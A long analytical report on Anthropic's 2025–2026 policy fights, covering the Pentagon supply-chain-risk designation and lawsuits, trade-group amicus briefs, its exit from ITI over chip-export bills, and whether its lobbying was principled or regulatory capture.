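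The size of Anthropic's legal bills is not established, but they must be substantial, because the company has fought two cases at once since March, with emergency motions in both. The bills come from the Pentagon dispute, so they are a cost of the legislative breaks only if the designation resulted from those breaks.

Anthropic also chose to spend money on donations to Public First Action and on federal lobbying. The lobbying covered many subjects, and a large AI company would have done some of it anyway.

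The cost to Anthropic of complying with the laws it backed is harder to estimate. Anthropic said SB 53 mostly required what the company already did, which suggests the additional expense was small. Its largest rivals had to meet the same requirements, so the law put Anthropic at little disadvantage against them.

Anthropic may also have lost influence over federal policy. Albergotti thought the company's best chance to shape policy was to work with the White House on executive orders, and that it jeopardised this by fighting the moratorium. That is plausible, particularly as Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. But no one has identified a decision that Anthropic could have changed by staying on better terms with Trump's staff.

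### A ledger of costs and gains

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for its share sale (Anthropic, 2026). Because the draft was confidential, investors could not yet read its accounts or list of risks. The revenue figures below come from press and investor reports. They are annualised rates, meaning full-year estimates made by multiplying a recent period's sales.

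Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Weiss Ratings cautioned that Anthropic may look larger than its peers because it reportedly counts some sales through cloud partners in full, while they count only their own share. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* gave a lower figure of $30 billion around the time of the draft, and put the company's valuation at $965 billion after a $65 billion funding round. Albergotti had described it as a $60 billion company a year earlier.

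In the table, "documented" means a record connects the cost or gain to Anthropic's legislative positions. "Plausible" means the connection makes sense but lacks direct evidence, and "unsupported" means the known evidence gives no good reason to assume a connection.

| Cost or gain | What happened | Link to the legislative breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs** | | |
| Goodwill at the White House | Staff complained about the moratorium lobbying, among other things | Documented |
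| Influence on federal policy | No specific lost opportunity known | Plausible |
| Government revenue | Agreement worth up to $200 million at risk; forecast losses of several billion dollars | Unsupported as a cause; plausible as an aggravating factor |
| June 2026 order | Foreign access restricted, then restored; cost not established | Unsupported |
| Legal expense | Two lawsuits since March 2026; cost not established | Same as for government revenue |
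| Political spending | $40 million in donations, plus part of the lobbying budget | Documented |
| Compliance | Mostly existing practice; cost not established | Documented, probably small |
| **Gains** | | |
| Valuation | From about $60 billion to $965 billion in a year | Unsupported |
| Annualised revenue | From about $9 billion to more than $65 billion in about seven months | Unsupported |
| Recruitment | No hiring figures | Plausible |
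| Standing with state lawmakers | Public thanks from Senator Wiener, and a hand in drafting SB 53 | Documented |

Albergotti suggested that Anthropic might find it easier to recruit AI researchers, who might see it as more principled than its rivals. Thirty-eight people working for major AI companies supported Anthropic in Lin's court, which is some sign of such goodwill. But they were defending it against the Pentagon, and people who admire a company don't necessarily apply to work there.

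Wiener's praise is better documented, but its value is uncertain. Anthropic might find it easier to be heard on future California bills, though it had already obtained many of its requests on SB 1047 without endorsing that bill.

### What the growth can and cannot show

Constantin observed in July that Anthropic was both the most isolated AI developer in Washington's policy disputes and the world's most valuable startup, and argued that the two were connected. Anthropic's growth shows that it could prosper while holding its political positions, but not that they did little harm to its business, because it might have grown faster without them.

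Anthropic's reported annualised revenue more than tripled between February and June 2026, from $14 billion to $47 billion, but this growth does not show that its quarrel with the government cost it nothing. If revenue would have reached $50 billion without the quarrel, for example, the quarrel would have cost Anthropic $3 billion a year.

Lin rejected a similar argument from the government, which cited Anthropic's growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation. She said growth after March 26 showed little because she had suspended the measures before her by then. The $965 billion valuation is also limited as evidence, because investors agreed to it in late May, when they knew about the designation but not the June order or the September appeals ruling.

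The loss could also be smaller than the value of the missing contracts. Anthropic had so many customers in 2026 that it was short of computing power, and it rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations, according to Particle News. It may therefore have recovered some of the lost government revenue by selling the unused capacity to private buyers.

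## How did the trade groups treat Anthropic afterwards, and why did it leave one?

Several trade groups that Anthropic had contradicted over AI legislation took its side when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in 2026. They were also protecting their other members, many of which use Claude in products they sell to the government. ITI was one of the groups that helped, but Anthropic left it in September 2026 over three bills on chip exports. There is no record of Anthropic leaving a group over AI safety legislation.

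### The letters of March 4

Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, and Anthropic received formal notice on March 5. The day before the notice, CCIA, BSA, SIIA and TechNet, each of which had opposed at least one of the two California bills, wrote jointly to the White House to try to change the government's mind. They praised the administration for promoting American leadership in AI, but warned that designating an American company would "inevitably lead to unintended consequences", according to CCIA (2026). CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in a separate statement that companies needed clear procedures and business certainty, and that using procurement law as "a sanction mechanism" would provide neither.

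The signatories represented Google and Apple, among others. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) judged that their support strengthened the campaign against the designation.

ITI wrote to Hegseth on the same day. According to Reuters' *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned' about declaring Anthropic* (2026), ITI objected to a designation "in response to a procurement dispute" and said the uncertainty could threaten the military's access to the best products, but did not name Anthropic. It may have wanted to defend a principle without taking sides between members, since OpenAI also belonged to ITI and had just made its own deal with the Pentagon. But Anthropic's backers Amazon and Nvidia were members too, and had money at stake in its survival.

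### The briefs against the Pentagon

TechNet, CCIA, ITI and SIIA then filed amicus briefs in both of Anthropic's lawsuits. According to TechNet, they warned in the California case that if the government could blacklist a company over a contractual disagreement, procurement would depend on "political favor rather than the rule of law". They made their case to the Washington appeals court on April 22 in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

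The trade groups argued that no procurement law allowed the Pentagon to declare Anthropic a security risk because it disliked the company's terms. They noted that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial products wherever practicable, and that companies usually sell these on their ordinary commercial terms.

The trade groups also accused the Pentagon of skipping required steps. Before an agency excludes a supplier under the law at issue, it must normally obtain a joint recommendation from its officials, give the company notice and a chance to respond, consider less intrusive measures and notify Congress. The Pentagon relied on an exception for urgent threats. The groups replied that it had not met the conditions for that exception, and they doubted the urgency because Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying the military for another six months. The appeals court upheld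 the designation in September.

The groups were open about their members' interest in the case. They wrote that the Pentagon's rules required a contractor to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". A software company that had never sold Claude to the Pentagon might still have used it to write code, test security or look for vulnerabilities. Once programmers have built code written by Claude into a product, the company often can't tell which lines came from Claude, let alone remove them cleanly.

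A March 6 Pentagon memo gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied. Members told the groups that officials were demanding changes within days or weeks, but that replacing Claude would take some of them at least six months. Members also did not know how broadly Hegseth's order to contractors applied. A cloud company with military contracts, for example, might have had to stop offering Claude even to customers with no connection to the government.

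These claims come from lobbyists trying to win a case. The groups did not name an affected company or estimate the total cost, so the scale of the disruption is hard to judge. But their account is credible, because a ban on using a programming tool affects much more of a contractor's work than a ban on reselling it.

The groups also feared that the Pentagon could treat other companies the same way. If an agency could use a security finding to win an argument over contract terms, they wrote, technology companies would have to reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. They said they would support the right of any company in a similar position to be heard in court. Their members also had a stake in Anthropic's free-speech claims, since they are often involved in First Amendment cases over age checks, social media bans and government control of algorithms.

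On June 17, Chamber of Progress made a different argument in a joint brief to the California court with FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The groups said the First Amendment protected Claude's safeguards as well as Anthropic's public statements about them, because Anthropic's staff had expressed the company's values in deciding what Claude would and would not do. They wrote that the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic change its opinions and then punished it for refusing, and they called the designation a "temper tantrum".

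Chamber of Progress said its interest was in opposing government attempts "to force or restrict access to speech". It had dismissed the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, but it could defend Anthropic's right to build safeguards without agreeing that anyone needed them. The argument may also help the group's partners in other disputes. If a model's design is protected speech, companies could use the same reasoning against state laws that dictate how models behave, though it would be harder to apply to SB 53, which mostly regulates what developers disclose. This account of the group's motives is an inference.

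### The Bartz brief

TechNet says it also led a brief supporting Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over copyright and AI training. CCIA, CTA, AI Progress and the startup group Engine Advocacy joined the brief. A district judge had allowed the plaintiffs to sue as a class, on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The groups told the federal appeals court in San Francisco that such a large case deprived AI companies of the chance to defend their actions and would discourage investment.

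Any developer that had trained models on copyrighted works had reason to fear a similar class action. Anthropic belonged to one of these groups, AI Progress. TechNet's announcement of the brief is undated, so it is weaker evidence of how the group treated Anthropic after their disagreements than the Pentagon briefs are.

### Did dissent cost Anthropic the groups' help?

There is no sign that the trade groups withheld help in court because Anthropic had disagreed with them on state AI laws. TechNet and CCIA had tried to defeat or amend both California bills and had welcomed the moratorium, yet they helped Anthropic repeatedly. Even Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the whole basis of the bills, supported Anthropic.

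In all these cases, however, the groups could help both Anthropic and their other members. A better test would be a dispute in which Anthropic needed help and the other members stood to gain nothing or to lose, but no such case is known. A trade group could also punish a dissenter in ways outsiders would probably never discover, such as giving it less say over the group's priorities. The safest conclusion is that a company can contradict a trade group on one bill and still get its help when their interests align.

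### The three chip bills

Anthropic and ITI disagreed about China's access to the chips used to train and run AI models. President Trump had approved limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China. In February 2026, Amodei went to Congress to argue for tighter limits, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). After meeting him, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced that she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would introduce a bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China.

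By the summer, three other bills had become the main vehicles for such restrictions. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described their terms as they stood in early December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
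- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, to catch smugglers.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, which come from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied countries would have 150 days to bring their own export controls into line.

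The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January and the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills. In July, senators agreed to put all three bills into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On August 27, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation urged House leaders to keep them there (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

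### The exit from ITI

A week later, on September 3, ITI asked the Armed Services committees of both houses to remove the bills, which it said would damage America's position in world markets. Senators had already cut the period in the AI OVERWATCH Act from two years to 18 months, but ITI still called it "an eternity", according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*.

ITI's senior vice president, Flynn, had explained the group's objections more fully in an article, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He argued that the bill's tracking requirements would make foreign customers doubt the reliability of American technology and push them towards suppliers elsewhere. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department's export-control bureau more staff and money instead.

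Supporters of the bills answered that existing controls needed to be harder to undo. A president can loosen rules set by executive decision, as Trump had done for some of Nvidia's chips, but would need Congress to repeal a statute. Supporters also wanted to keep the best chips and chipmaking tools away from China's military and AI laboratories.

Axios reported on September 8 that Anthropic supported all three bills and ended its ITI membership because the group was trying to block them. The article did not quote Anthropic. ITI's spokesperson also said that Anthropic had left over "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the bills should not advance in the defence bill. The spokesperson added that "our membership is aligned" in believing that the bills would undermine American technology.

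The members did not all agree while Anthropic was still one of them. ITI (2025) had said a year earlier that its letters expressed members' collective opinions, not any single company's position. Legislators may therefore reasonably assume that a dissenting member shares the collective opinion unless it publicly objects.

The bills survived ITI's campaign. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence bill, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission. As of December 4, neither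 house had passed the final defence bill, so the restrictions were not yet law.

Anthropic's departure probably had little effect on this result. The bills had nearly unanimous support in committee and were in the Senate's package two months before Anthropic left ITI.

### Why leave ITI and stay in TechNet?

Anthropic and the trade groups had disagreed before, over chip exports. In December 2024, TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIIA and the Semiconductor Industry Association sent a letter asking the Biden administration to reconsider its draft export controls on AI, according to SIIA (2024). The table lists that letter alongside the disputes involving TechNet and ITI. Anthropic is known to have joined only these two of the groups it publicly contradicted.

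| Dispute | Group's position | Was Anthropic a member? | Did it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | TechNet opposed | Yes | No known exit |
| Draft AI export controls, December 2024 | TechNet and ITI opposed | TechNet: probably; ITI: not established | No known exit |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | TechNet and ITI supported | TechNet: probably; ITI: not established | No known exit |
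| SB 53, 2025 | TechNet opposed unless amended | Probably | No known exit |
| Three chip export bills, 2026 | ITI opposed | Yes | Left ITI |

Anthropic is probably still a member of TechNet. The group's list of member announcements includes Anthropic's arrival, but it records new members and would not necessarily show a departure. The Axios report on Anthropic's exit from ITI is stronger evidence, because it mentioned the company's earlier splits with the industry but not an exit from any other group.

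Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left ITI over chips after tolerating TechNet's positions on AI safety. Chip controls probably mattered more to Amodei's plans, though this is an inference. He had lobbied for them in person, and four days after news of the exit, he published his essay on slowing AI development, which tied any slowdown to American companies' lead over Chinese ones. If chip controls protect that lead, ITI was working against something his proposal depended on.

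Anthropic apparently stayed in TechNet after TechNet signed the December 2024 letter, which is a problem for this explanation. But that letter concerned draft rules from an administration with weeks left in office, whereas in September 2026 the bills were close to passing and ITI was asking Congress to remove them from the defence bill it passes every year. Anthropic had reason to take ITI's letter seriously, because Nvidia had lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

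Anthropic may also have had less to lose by leaving ITI than by leaving TechNet. ITI does much of its work in Washington, where Anthropic had its own lobbyists. TechNet also follows bills in state capitals, where its help may be harder to replace. Anthropic left ITI before the appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation, but ITI had filed its brief months earlier, so Anthropic did not lose that help by leaving.

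The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. If Anthropic joined ITI after the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, the chip bills may have been its first serious disagreement with the group. TechNet would then be the only group whose opposition to AI safety legislation Anthropic is known to have tolerated as a member.

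## Was Anthropic acting on principle or seeking an advantage?

There is little sign that Anthropic backed AI laws to keep small competitors out of the market, which is the most common charge against it. It is much harder to tell a sincere fear of catastrophe from a wish to look responsible, because both would have led the company to most of the same positions. Amodei says a reputation for safety helps Anthropic.

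The table sets out what each motive predicts.

| Question | Concern about catastrophic risk | Regulatory capture | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules would Anthropic back? | Those that reduce risk, even if they cost it a lot | Those that cost rivals more than they cost Anthropic | Popular ones that cost it little |
| How would it treat small developers? | Exempt them unless their models are dangerous | Burden them | Exempt them, to avoid bad publicity |
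| What would it ask for in private? | The same as in public | Terms that favour it over competitors | Less than in public |

The motives can coexist, and Anthropic's founders, lobbyists and investors need not share the same ones.

### The capture charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", attacked Anthropic on X on October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

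Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). According to 404 Media, he described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns.

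Sacks made a clearer economic argument in reply to Amodei's outline of November 30, 2026. He called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If testing, audits and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but 4% for one earning $500 million.

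Exempting small companies only partly answers this argument. The start-ups most likely to threaten Anthropic are those growing fast enough to cross the thresholds, which legislators can lower later. Developers of open-weight models have a further problem, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could gain customers if regulation made powerful open ones scarcer.

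Bokhari (2026) made this case in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, published in The American Conservative in August. He called Anthropic the "most glaring holdout" from the July letter supporting open-weight models and suspected that its motives were "considerably more self-serving" than public safety. He acknowledged that Amodei did not want to ban open models, but thought two of Amodei's proposals could severely restrict them: mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one).

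When Amodei called for a general slowdown in September, the criticism widened. The Patriot Post, a conservative website, accused AI companies in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The comparison has some merit, since companies that agree to develop more slowly also agree to compete less. According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down at all. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

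Other critics suspected a publicity campaign. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning had set off the September debate. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company backed organisations that warn about AI. Even if both claims are true, they are weak evidence of motive, because people who sincerely feared AI would also fund groups to warn about it.

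### Anthropic's answers

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the LinkedIn co-founder also defended the company.

Amodei replied at greater length on October 21, 2025. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue "to protect startups", and had proposed an early version of it. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic could easily want more of those and still want fewer start-ups that train competing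 models.

The argument resumed in August 2026 on the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, a second-hand account that deserves little weight. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

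Amodei's reply was more useful because people can check it against the bills. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power, but he considered this very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

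Sacks predicted that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, and that companies would have to wait for approval of their models while China raced ahead. Kahn answered that restaurant chains also find it easier than small restaurants to comply with regulation, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs much less than training a frontier model. But that difference also weakens Sacks's argument, since a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to comply with regulation.

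Amodei wrote in November that only a law could ensure that every company complied with a slowdown. A developer that waits while its rivals continue may lose its customers without making anyone safer. Acting alone, Anthropic nevertheless adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

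### Did Anthropic's proposals shut out small developers?

Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for state AI laws. SB 1047 had been introduced months before Anthropic asked for changes, and most of the AI laws that states passed in 2024 did not concern frontier models. But Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Anthropic had helped pass frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

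Complying with these laws took Anthropic little extra work, as the capture theory predicts, and rivals without similar practices would have had more to do. But in its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with policies like its own, so the law put its strongest competitors at little disadvantage. The other two companies that faced SB 53's strictest duties in 2025 were Meta and xAI, and having to publish a transparency report was unlikely to drive either out of the market.

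Sacks accuses Anthropic of using regulatory capture to close the market to newcomers. Capture would be most likely to hurt small developers, but SB 53's thresholds spare them most of its duties. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 are even harder to square with the accusation. The original bill's regulator and large fines could have deterred newcomers, yet Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the regulator, limit the fines, and make it easier for other companies to adapt existing models. Many of its requests would also have spared Anthropic trouble, so they are consistent with ordinary self-interest, but they would have made the market easier to enter.

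Anthropic's 2026 proposals give the critics more evidence. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wanted in July to require testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. A start-up with a very capable open model would therefore have to test it. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but also with concern about catastrophe, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company. TechNet and CCIA had themselves complained in 2025 that SB 53 ignored powerful models from small developers. Critics can object to either kind of threshold, since one based on company size exempts some risky models and one based on capability covers some small companies.

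The proposed speed limit on self-improving AI is a poor way to achieve regulatory capture. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop its successor. The company with the best model would lose the most from waiting, because its competitors would have time to catch up. If Karpf was right that Anthropic was ahead, it was asking for a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals.

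### The charge that Anthropic asks for too little

Many safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic supports only rules it finds acceptable. Its support for SB 53 is some evidence for this. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic listed an incentive to make safety plans effective, such as liability, as one of three "essential" elements of frontier regulation. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak plans and risk little more than public disapproval. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which relied on transparency and created no such liability.

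In June 2026, Amodei explained that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". This is plausible given Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but it fits less well with the draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated in autumn 2026, when lawmakers were already considering stronger measures. Hashim noted that Anthropic had always presented itself as willing to push for tough regulation even against its own interests, and thought the draft read as though the company had put its business interests first.

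The most prominent attack was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and which came out on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

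More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The offering went ahead despite the statement and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

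Such a varied group could agree that Anthropic's lobbying was self-serving because its members meant incompatible things by it. Verdon's camp thinks the company wants too much regulation, while PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety think it wants too little. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the center's announcement as saying that Anthropic "lobbied to weaken AI safety bills". If this refers to SB 1047, it is harsher than the view of Nathan Calvin of the center's sister organisation, who defended the amendments at the time.

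The center also objects that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. This is the most serious evidence against the view that Anthropic acted on principle, because keeping those commitments could have hurt Anthropic far more than any law it had endorsed. SB 53 could not have prevented the change, because it doesn't require developers to promise a pause.

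Amodei has not pointed to a document that answers the center's charges one by one, but two of his essays address their substance. In June he wrote that rigid safety lists had repeatedly failed in Anthropic's own policy. He said requirements that turned out to matter very little could consume 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. This is a good reason to revise a list of tests but a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, since a company can keep such a promise and still update the tests that trigger it.

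On November 30, twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that if Anthropic ever concluded that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That is a kind of pause commitment, but Anthropic alone would decide when it applied, and he gave no test outsiders could use to hold the company to it.

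He also responded to the accusation of racing, arguing that if Anthropic builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially, it can push other companies to become safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admitted to "a real tension", because this works best if Anthropic leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

### Telling the motives apart

Under Amodei's theory, reputation is unusually hard to separate from principle. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media. On this account, Anthropic makes its rivals safer by having a good reputation, so benefiting from one is no evidence for or against his sincerity. Investors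 did not seem to mind the caution, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait.

Most of Anthropic's public record is compatible with all three motives. It could have endorsed SB 53 to reduce risk, to burden Meta and xAI slightly, or to please Californian lawmakers. The same motives could explain its $40 million in donations to Public First Action. Its support for limits on chip exports could reflect fear of China's military, a wish to hold back Chinese competitors, or both.

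Anthropic's private actions are more informative, but the evidence they provide is mixed. Its early, unannounced lobbying against the moratorium annoyed the White House and won no public credit, so it is hard to explain as image-building. But the leaked draft bill would have required less than Anthropic had proposed publicly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, said that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. This explains why the draft included no limit on pace, but not why it made dangerous models so hard to block.

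The timing of Anthropic's demands is also some evidence that it was sincere. In August 2024 it told Newsom that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the field had better established practices. Twenty-two months later, Amodei asked for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic could afford much more compliance by then, but it had stated the condition in advance, when it was far smaller and could not know how large it would become.

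The evidence best fits a company whose leaders fear catastrophic AI but usually back rules that let them keep building it. Future events could test that judgement. If a bill close to Amodei's November outline comes to a vote, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support a wait at least four times as long as the 14 days it adopted voluntarily. If a rival releases a better model, Anthropic will be tempted to shorten even those 14 days. Lawmakers could also test the capture theory directly by offering small and open-weight developers free government testing. If Anthropic looked for reasons to object instead of welcoming the offer, that would suggest it wanted a barrier against competitors rather than less risk.
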